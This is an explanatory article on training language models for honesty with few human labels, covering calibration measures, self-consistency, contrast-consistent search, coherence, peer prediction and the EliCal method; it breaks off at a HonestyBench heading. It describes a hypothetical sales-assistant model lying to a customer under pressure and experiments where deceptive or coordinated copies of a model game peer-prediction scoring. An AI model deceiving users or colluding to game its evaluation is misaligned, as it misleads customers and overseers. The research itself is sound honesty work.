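# Training language models to be honest with few human labels

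## What honesty means here and where human labels come in

Honesty training tries to make a language model's answers reflect what the model has learned and how reliable that knowledge is. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can produce a fluent sentence even when its training did not supply the fact the sentence needs, so an invented date looks like a real one. Researchers commonly list honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness as the main aims of training such models. Training for honesty usually requires correctness labels, which record whether an answer is right and come from a person or an answer key. These labels are expensive, and for some questions nobody can supply them, so researchers have looked for cheaper signals, many of which they compute from the model's own outputs.

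Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of the aim in *Alignment for Honesty*. They took from the *Analects* of Confucius the idea that a model should answer a question when it knows the answer and admit when it does not. They added that it must not be so cautious that it declines questions it could have answered.

### Accuracy, calibrated honesty and sincerity

People who call an AI system honest may mean any of three properties. The most familiar is accuracy, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly and is not really a form of honesty. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, so a model that says it opened in 1923 is wrong, however carefully it hedges.

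Calibrated honesty means stating or acting on a confidence that matches one's real chance of being right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a model's answer with 80% confidence should be right four times in five. Acting on a confidence includes abstaining, or declining to answer, for instance by saying "I'm not sure". Ni and colleagues apply their definition to each question separately. The ideal confidence for a question is the proportion of the model's possible answers that are correct, which they estimate from twenty sampled answers. This is stricter than checking that about 80% of all answers given with 80% confidence are right, because a model could pass the looser check by reporting its average accuracy on every question.

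Sincerity means not asserting what one believes to be false, whether or not the belief is correct. Suppose a retailer uses a model as a sales assistant. When asked neutrally whether a watch is waterproof, the model answers no, but when instructed to close the sale, it assures a customer that the watch is waterproof. That assurance is insincere even if the watch really is waterproof. As a working definition of a model's "belief", researchers often use the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it either way. The MASK benchmark, for example, compares neutral answers with what a model asserts under pressure.

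Improving one property need not improve the others. More training text can raise accuracy while the model stays just as sure of its remaining errors, and a model that never lies may still be badly overconfident. A model that gets 40% of questions right and learns to report 40% confidence instead of 95% has improved in calibrated honesty without learning any new facts. This improvement is no evidence that the model will not lie, because matching confidence to accuracy does not change what it asserts when a prompt tells it to state a falsehood or gives it another reason to mislead.

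### How training works and where the labels go in

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This stage needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the correct next token. The model learns which continuations are likely, but a likely-looking answer to an obscure question is often wrong.

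Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A short program can do the scoring if it only has to check a final answer. Where no program can judge the response, developers often use a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's judgments, such as which of two responses they preferred. The reward model also learns the errors in those judgments. If people favoured confident answers that they could not check, reinforcement learning will make the model's responses more confident.

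Researchers can use correctness labels at any point after pretraining. To teach a model to abstain by fine-tuning, they can sample several of its answers to each question and label each answer right or wrong. The training target is then a correct answer for questions the model usually gets right and "I don't know" for those it usually gets wrong. To teach the model to state its confidence, they use the fraction of correct answers as the target, so 14 right answers out of 20 give a target of 0.7. In reinforcement learning, the labels determine the reward, which might be +1 for a right answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

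Testing also requires labels. Even if a method trains only on the model's own outputs, checking whether the trained model's confidence matches its accuracy still requires someone to determine which answers were right.

The most obvious cost of human labels is experts' time. One question in *AA-Omniscience*, a knowledge test from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and few people could tell that 28.0 is wrong without finding the right reference table. No one can check the answers to some other questions, such as whether a twenty-year forecast is sound or whether an argument too long for anyone to follow contains a flaw.

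Correctness labels also go out of date when the model changes. An answer key records facts about the world and may last for years, but a correctness label records whether one particular model got a question right, and the next model will get different questions right. Ni and colleagues therefore needed separate labels for each of the three models in their main dataset. The training part holds 567,647 questions, and each model answered every question twenty-one times, which gives nearly 12 million answers to mark per model. New domains also require new labels, since a model's record on trivia may be a poor guide to how overconfident it is about law.

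Ni and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, grade those 12 million answers, and no person read them. The model compared each answer with a reference answer. The questions and reference answers came from public datasets, including TriviaQA from 2017 and HotpotQA from 2018. Yang and colleagues also used existing answer keys, which they applied by text matching and with ChatGPT. Many of the "human" labels in this research come from answer keys that people wrote years ago for some other purpose and that a grading model now applies. AA-Omniscience is more automated, because a software agent also writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters them. People review the result, and a Google model grades the answers. Jackson and colleagues picked that grader because it agreed with manual grading more than the other models they tried did.

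A study that trains on a thousand labels where others used half a million has usually not saved any human work, because the answer key already covered the half million. It estimates how much work people would save in a domain that has no key, and such a domain may also be harder than trivia in other ways. The marks also contain errors from both the key and the grader. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it revised questions that were ambiguous or wrong, among other changes.

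### The cheaper signals

Token probability is the most direct substitute for a correctness label. The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35. Researchers can correct for length, but Ni and colleagues point out that tokens that don't affect the meaning can still outweigh the one that states the fact. Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is, but models tend to overstate their confidence.

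Self-consistency is the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that mean the same as its main answer. If fifteen of twenty samples name the same author, the score is 0.75, even if the wording differs. The method requires many samples per question and a way to decide, often with another model, which answers match in meaning. It fails to catch confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives consistently or with high probability, so a misconception that appears in all twenty samples gets a perfect score.

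The same idea can be applied to statements instead of answers. The model labels a batch of statements as true or false. The researcher then searches for the set of labels that fits together best according to the model's own probabilities and trains the model on that set, using no outside labels at any step.

Other substitutes use a second judge. A weaker supervisor, which may be a smaller model or a person with less expertise, can label examples for a stronger model. The hope is that the stronger model will learn the intended concept and not the supervisor's mistakes. A model grader can also mark the answers. If it has an answer key, it only has to recognise whether an answer means the same as the key, and the knowledge still comes from people. Without a key, it has to work out the answer itself, and its marks are guesses when it can't.

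Except for a grader with an answer key, all these signals measure some kind of agreement or confidence, either within one model or between two judges, rather than whether an answer is true. We need argument and experiment to determine whether they track the truth closely enough to train on.

### Ranking, calibration error and coverage

Researchers score the results with several measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model gives five answers, each with a confidence:

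| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Confidence after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | 0.45 |
| B | 0.8 | wrong | 0.40 |
| C | 0.7 | right | 0.35 |
| D | 0.4 | wrong | 0.20 |
| E | 0.3 | wrong | 0.15 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots how many right and wrong answers score above a confidence threshold as the threshold moves. The two right answers (A and C) and three wrong ones (B, D and E) make six right-wrong pairs. A scores higher than all three wrong answers, and C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

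Halving every confidence leaves the order of the answers and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged, although the model now gives its best answer 45% confidence instead of 90%. This is because AUROC measures whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, not whether its confidence is calibrated.

Expected calibration error does. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

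ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

An error of zero is perfect. With one bin above 0.5 and one below, answers A, B and C have an average confidence of 0.80 and two of the three are right, a gap of 0.13. Answers D and E have an average confidence of 0.35 and both are wrong, a gap of 0.35. The weighted average of the two gaps is 0.22. After the confidences are halved, all five answers fall in the lower bin, with an average confidence of 0.31 against a 40% success rate, and the error drops to 0.09. Much of that improvement comes from where the bins are placed. If A, B and C stay in one bin and D and E in another, the error after halving is 0.23. The choice of bins matters less with thousands of answers, but it still has some effect.

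A model can also have zero calibration error when its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gave all five answers a confidence of 0.4, its calibration error would be zero, since two of the five are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, counting ties as half. A thorough evaluation therefore needs both measures. Ni and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure and calibration error as a supplement, so their main results concern ranking. The distinction also matters for labels, because a signal from the model's own outputs may rank answers well, but making 0.8 mean 80% requires some knowledge of how often the model is right.

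Coverage is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining. If the model in the table answers only when its confidence is above 0.5, coverage is 60% and two of its three answers are right, compared with two of five if it answers everything. With a threshold of 0.85, it gives one correct answer and coverage drops to 20%. Nearly any model can look reliable at low enough coverage, so an error rate means little without a coverage figure. Jackson and colleagues found that a model that declined every question on their 2025 test would have come fourth out of 36, because most of the real models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Of the 36, the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

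### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis still runs on new models, shows the problem as it stands in late 2026. The 2025 version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A model gets no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. The firm then calculates the model's wrong answers as a share of all its wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is closer to what it measures. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions would have a guessing rate of 50%.

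Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) puts it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra both had a rate of 50%.

GPT-6.2 Astra gets at most a quarter of all questions wrong, so the 59% figure does not mean that most of its answers are wrong. Only one model is more accurate, so Astra must get at least 58% of questions right, the share that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gets right. The same calculation for Argon gives about 2% of questions wrong.

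More capable models still guess, sometimes more than weaker ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index of capability, but its guessing rate is nine points higher. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, but its guessing rate is 11% to Argon's 4%. In the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of those it misses. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, when they measured 39% accuracy and 81% guessing for OpenAI's GPT-5, against 16% and 26% for Anthropic's much less knowledgeable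 Claude 4.5 Haiku.

These rates depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's rate was 15% on the previous version of the test, a month before it was 4% on the updated one. The update removed questions that were public or too easy, added new ones and corrected others. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. The difference between the two models is large on both versions, but the exact figure for either model is not reliable.

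Developers' own numbers can look very different. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. A model that guesses on half of the hard questions it misses can hardly have a 2% rate by the same measure, so OpenAI's figure must measure something else. Comparing such rates requires knowing what each is a percentage of.

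A guessing rate also doesn't fully test calibrated honesty, because it records only whether the model answered. A wrong answer the model is 95% confident in counts the same as a blind guess. The rate doesn't measure sincerity either, since a model may believe its wrong answers.

Models may guess so often partly because of how the industry scores them. Most tests reward right answers and don't penalize wrong ones, which, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched its test, gives laboratories a reason to train models that attempt every question. On most tests, an answer with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and an abstention earns nothing. Under the net score, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average (0.2 minus 0.8). The break-even point is a 50% chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model maximizing the net score would answer whenever it was more than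 half sure, and some of those answers would be wrong. The general index that Artificial Analysis published in October 2026 gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and not guessing a weight of 5%.

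## What theory says about agreement as a substitute for truth

If eighteen of a model's twenty answers to a question name the same wrong person, its self-consistency is 0.9 and its accuracy is at most 0.1. Training that uses self-consistency as the target for stated confidence would teach this model to report 90% confidence in a wrong answer. Agreement is evidence of truth only under assumptions about how models go wrong, and some of those assumptions can fail in ways that unlabelled data cannot reveal.

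### Errors have to scatter

The usual reason for trusting agreement is that a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so samples that agree have probably found the right one. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, and q₁, q₂ and so on the chances of the various wrong answers. Then:

Pr(two samples agree) = p² + q₁² + q₂² + …

If the errors are spread over many wrong answers, each q is small, its square adds little, and agreement depends almost entirely on p. Agreement is 0.81 for a model that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten answers, and 0.10 for one that is right 30% of the time and spreads them evenly over seventy. But if all the errors fall on a single wrong answer, the formula becomes p² + (1 − p)², which gives 0.82 whether the model is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

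Self-consistency can get worse at detecting errors as a model improves. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model knows the answers to 60, guesses differently each time on 30, and repeats a misconception on 10. Of its 70 consistent answers, 60 are right, and self-consistency has an AUROC of about 0.88. A better model might learn the 30 answers that the first one guessed at but keep the 10 misconceptions. Its consistent answers are right 90% of the time, up from 86%, but the AUROC falls to 0.5, no better than chance, because the model repeats its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones.

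Real models show some of this pattern. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if fifteen samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. As the models got larger, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while the other, scattered errors became much rarer. A detector that measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on scattered errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of that drop follows from the definition, since no correct answer can be more consistent than an error with perfect agreement. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, still reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, but it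 had to be trained on correctness labels.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with fifty samples per question. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in all twelve comparisons but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. In every pairing it was higher on AIME, a mathematics competition with a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options. That fits the scatter condition, because wrong answers to a four-option question can be spread over only three options.

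GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, and its answers were less consistent. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions, so some of the agreement had nothing to do with content. These are 2025 models answering without extended reasoning. A smaller check of 48 questions on Anthropic's more recent Claude Opus 4.7 also found high agreement on most of them, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong.

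### A statement and its negation

True statements also follow rules of logic, which methods based on agreement between samples do not use. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) builds a method on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In this method, called contrast-consistent search, researchers write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations on both versions. They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", which removes most of the difference due to the words themselves. A probe then maps each version's activations to a probability that the version is true.

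Call these numbers p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average, over all questions, of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so a probe could minimize it by giving 0.5 to everything. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of the two probabilities is zero, so a probe could minimize it by giving 0 to everything. Together the terms rule out both shortcuts, since always giving 0.5 results in a loss of 0.25 per question and always giving 0 results in a loss of 1.

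The formula uses no labels. Across ten datasets, and leaving out one model that had already trained on most of them, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The same models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on labels reached 83.7%. However, the loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both readings and kept the better score. They also described a way to choose the right reading without labels. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, and a probe with true and false swapped would break this rule.

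Their case for the method rests on the claim that few features in a model other than truth are likely to be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved two theorems against it. The first takes any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, whatever it is based on. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero and reproduces h exactly. The second starts from any probe, however good or bad its loss, and any labelling of the questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the labelling, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The new probe gives the chosen labelling and has the same loss as the old one. (This proof uses a symmetric version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

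An example with four questions is enough to show the problem. The model reads text that includes the opinions of a character named Alice, who is wrong about two of the questions.

| Question | True answer | Alice's answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Alice probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 7 a prime number? | yes | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Lisbon in Spain? | no | yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | no | no | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
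| Does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain? | yes | no | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

On Lisbon, the Alice probe has a consistency loss of [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and a confidence loss of min(1, 0)² = 0. The same calculation gives zero for the other rows, so both probes have a total loss of zero, although one is right on every question and the other on half. Four questions can be labelled in sixteen ways, and each labelling has a probe with zero loss.

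The theorems prove that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that training may not find them. A linear probe can only pick out a feature that the activations represent along some direction, which excludes most random labellings of a large dataset. The probe could still pick out a character's opinion, since a model needs to keep track of who believes what to predict text. The feature that training finds depends on which is most salient, and in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments it was often not the truth.

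Adding more rules of logic would exclude more labellings, but a character with coherent beliefs can satisfy all the rules. A few labels are more useful for separating truth from such a character's beliefs. Labelling the Lisbon question separates truth from Alice's opinion, but labelling the question about 7 doesn't, because she is right about it. If a researcher can list k candidate features, about log₂ k well-chosen labels may be enough to pick one out, so going from no labels to ten makes a large difference.

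### Coherence across many questions

Another approach asks how well a model's answers to many different questions fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model:

coherence = log₂ Pr(a₁) + log₂ Pr(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ Pr(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

In their example, a model has to predict which sauce someone puts on burgers and which on fries. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to each of the four combinations of mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. When each food is considered separately, mustard (0.35) is more likely than mayonnaise (0.3) on burgers, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair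 of answers. Considering questions jointly can therefore correct an answer that looked best in isolation, but coherence is still measured by the model's own probabilities.

Coherence with the sign reversed is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in the most efficient code the model allows. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues use this to bound accuracy. Suppose a researcher has N randomly chosen labelled questions and picks the set of answers that best trades off fitting those labels against coherence. If the true answers to all the questions take D bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ

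accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4D + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) ÷ N]

With D = 100 bits and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees only 36% accuracy from a thousand labels and 80% from ten thousand. It guarantees nothing without labels. For that case, the paper offers a conjecture and a heuristic argument, in which the model's pretraining text replaces the labels.

According to the formula, coherence should help when D is small. D is small when pretraining has made the true answers easy to predict from one another, as with arithmetic, where one rule generates many answers. It is large for a list of unrelated facts. A false belief that many texts repeat, along with everything that would follow from it, may take fewer bits than the truth, and coherence would then favour the false belief. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues also prove that the prior closest to the process that generated the true answers gives the best worst-case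 bound, which is why they use a pretrained model. They add that a method with the best worst-case bound can still do worse than others on typical problems.

In the researchers' test, a Llama model with a billion parameters revised its answers to sets of 100 grade-school maths problems to make them more coherent. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over forty rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%, but finding that round requires correctness labels. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set, which the researchers suspect was coherent but inaccurate. Internal coherence maximization, in which a model labels statements for its own training, optimizes a closely related quantity.

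### Peer prediction

Economists have a different approach to judging reports that nobody can check. Peer prediction pays a person according to how well their report helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models, with three roles. The source is the model whose answer is being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a third model, possibly much weaker, that predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

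log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

where both probabilities come from the expert. The models take turns in the roles, and the scores are averaged. The expert can earn a score of its own for accurate probabilities, so it has no reason to distort them.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of honest answers is. If everyone else is honest, no participant can then expect to gain by reporting something else, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score, because the average score under honest reporting equals the mutual information between two participants' answers, which is how much one answer reveals about the other, and altering an answer cannot make it more informative.

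Suppose two models each answer yes or no. Their honest answers are both yes with probability 0.4, both no with probability 0.4, and mixed in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.1. Each model's honest answer is yes half the time, and when one model's is yes, the other's is too with probability 0.8. The score is therefore log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.47 nats (units of the natural logarithm) when the reports match and log(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = −0.92 when they differ. Honest reports match 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. If one model flips its answers, the reports match only 20% of the time and the average falls to −0.64. If both flip, the reports match 80% of the time again and the average is still 0.19.

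These figures assume an expert that expects honest reports. The results change if the expert has learned what the models actually do:

| Strategy | Average score, expert expects honesty | Average score, expert knows the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| One flips | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| Both flip | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Both always say yes | 0.47 | 0 |

If only one model flips its answers, an expert that has adapted to this can reverse them, so the model's score doesn't fall. Two models that always say yes score zero, because their answers give an adapted expert no information. The theorem's claim that honesty scores at least as high as any other equilibrium depends on this adaptation. With a fixed expert that keeps treating their answers as honest, two models that always say yes would score more than twice as high as two honest ones. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen's main training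 run, the expert was not trained but saw a few earlier answers from both models before each prediction, so it falls somewhere between the two columns.

Even with an adaptive expert, honesty only ties with both models flipping. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that every scheme of this kind has the same limit. If two worlds are identical except that yes and no are swapped, flipped reports in either world look exactly like honest reports in the other, so a payment rule that depends only on the reports must pay them the same. A rule that always paid honest models more than models that all flip would therefore have to pay more for honesty in the first world than in the second, and also more in the second than in the first. This is impossible, so no such rule exists unless the designer already knows something about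 which answers to expect.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) plays down this gap, arguing that coordinated flipping is unnatural, risky and at least as much work as honesty. That is reasonable for strangers filling in a survey. For models in training, a better reason to play it down is that free-form answers can be wrong in many ways. Two models that lie without coordinating will usually tell different lies, which do not predict each other well. Using agreement as a substitute for truth therefore depends on lies differing between models, just as it depends on errors differing.

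Qiu, Carroll and Allen's tests with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B partly support this. When a 7-billion-parameter expert did the scoring, deceptive copies scored lower than honest ones if they were a minority, and higher if they made up half the group or more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, results were mixed only when three of the four copies were deceptive. In that setting, a copy still usually gained by switching from deception to honesty. Qiu, Carroll and Allen acknowledge that their theorems cover one participant deviating alone and do not cover collusion.

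### Beliefs, priors and copies

Peer prediction rewards a model for reporting its private answer, but the proof does not require that answer to be true. If both models in the example favour yes because of the same misconception, reporting yes honestly still earns 0.19, and a model that reported the truth instead would earn less. At best, the method encourages sincerity. A rise in accuracy after training, such as the recovery that Qiu, Carroll and Allen measured in a model they had first trained to deceive, shows that the model already had the information to give better answers.

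The shared prior is a strong assumption for models with different training data, and their second theorem relaxes it. Each participant and expert draws its prior independently from one population. Two constants limit how much the priors can vary: I₀ caps how far one participant's answer can shift the log-probability of another's, and L₀ caps how far two priors can differ on the log-probability of an answer. If |A| is the number of possible answers, and there are at least

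16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

participants and as many experts, then with probability 1 − δ no participant can gain more than ε by deviating from honesty.

With I₀ = L₀ = 1 (which lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives almost 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts for a four-option question. For free-form answers of up to about a thousand characters, it gives around 1.6 million of each, because |A| is vastly larger. Smaller groups may work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the theorem guarantees nothing for a training run with four participants and one expert.

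The four participants in that run were copies of one Llama model, one of which had instructions to deceive. Copies share a prior with one another, but they fit the theory's other assumptions badly. The second theorem needs priors drawn independently, and a thousand copies count as one draw. The expert, a different and much smaller model, is not a typical member of the same population either. The guarantee against deviation also assumes that one participant can change while the others stay honest. If training updates weights that all the copies share, they change together, and the lone flipper's −0.64 does not apply. Qiu, Carroll and Allen trained on answers they had collected beforehand, so the copies could not adapt to one another and the run did not test what happens at equilibrium.

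Copies also have no private information. Given the question, two answers from the same model with the same prompt are independent draws from one distribution. An expert that knew the distribution would learn nothing about one answer from the other, and every score would be zero. Scores differ from zero only because the expert is uncertain about the distribution. For example, an expert that thinks the model is equally likely to say yes 89% of the time or no 89% of the time would arrive at the probabilities in the worked example. For honest copies, peer prediction therefore rewards answers that are typical of the model, much as self-consistency does, and the wrong name given in eighteen of twenty samples would score well.

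### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using different models instead of copies helps to the extent that their errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

Pr(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

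Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues used probes on the activations of fifteen open-weight models and found that the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. At a 20% error rate, those correlations would lead both models to accept 9.8% of false claims within a family and 8.2% between families. The measured rates were 9.8% and 8.9%, and the small advantage of mixing families disappeared with another type of probe.

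Other studies have also found that models share errors. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

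Tan and colleagues reported a much lower rate. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. The 87% figure covers only cases where the models had already failed, on questions with a handful of options. The 9.6% figure includes questions that the second model got right, on tests where it could write any answer, and counts only errors that were repeated every time. A second model from another family can expose many of the first one's confident errors, especially if it is more capable, but not the errors both models share.

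Unlabelled answers cannot reveal how many errors models share. Gorbett and colleagues consider pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they agree with each other and each accepts only one claim, just as two correct models would. The same verdicts would be correct if the other claim were true, so no statistic computed from the verdicts alone can distinguish shared error from shared knowledge.

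Without labels, only explicit contradictions prove an error. When two models both accept two claims that contradict each other, each model must be wrong about at least one of them. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently would rarely contradict itself, so this check would find fewer errors even if just as many remained.

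## Confidence training with few correctness labels

*Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration* (Ni et al.) introduces a training method called Elicitation-Then-Calibration, or EliCal. A model first learns from about 560,000 questions without correctness labels, then from 1,000 questions with them. The second stage uses labels to show which of the model's consistent answers are wrong, which unlabelled answers cannot do. The paper was posted in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

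They argue that training normally uses correctness labels both to teach a model to produce a confidence score and to make that score match how often the model is right. If self-generated labels are enough for the first step, correctness labels are needed only for the second, which should take far fewer of them.

### How EliCal works

For each question, the model gives a main answer r̃ by choosing the most likely token at every step. It then gives k more answers, r₁ to rₖ, by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Two averages over these samples supply the training targets:

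self-consistency = (1/k) × Σ s(rᵢ, r̃)

accuracy = (1/k) × Σ a(rᵢ)

Here s is 1 if a sample means the same as the main answer and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if a sample is correct and 0 otherwise. Ni and colleagues used k = 20. Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, and its main answer is Paris. If 14 of the 20 samples say Paris, five say St. Louis and one says London, self-consistency is 0.70, which we can compute without knowing the right answer. Accuracy is 0.25, because the right answer is St. Louis.

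Ni and colleagues left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small addition to them. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × AB

The rank r is the number of columns in A and of rows in B, and α scales the change. Ni and colleagues set r to 8 and α to 16. A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 16 million numbers, while its A and B together have 64,000, so training takes little compute. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly.

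The adapted model reads the question, and a linear output layer turns the final layer's activations at the question's last token, h, into a confidence score:

ĉ = w · h + b

Training adjusts w, b and the adapters to minimize the average of (ĉ − target)². Stage one uses self-consistency as the target for all 567,647 training questions. Stage two starts from stage one's adapters and output layer and uses accuracy as the target for 1,000 randomly chosen questions. If the Olympics question were among them, its target would drop from 0.70 to 0.25. After training, computing the score takes one pass through the model, before it answers, instead of twenty sampled answers.

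One label here means one question with a reference answer. The accuracy target for each question is an average over twenty sampled answers, so 1,000 labelled questions require marking 20,000 answers. In a field without an answer key, people would have to write the 1,000 reference answers, but a grading model could do the marking.

### HonestyBench

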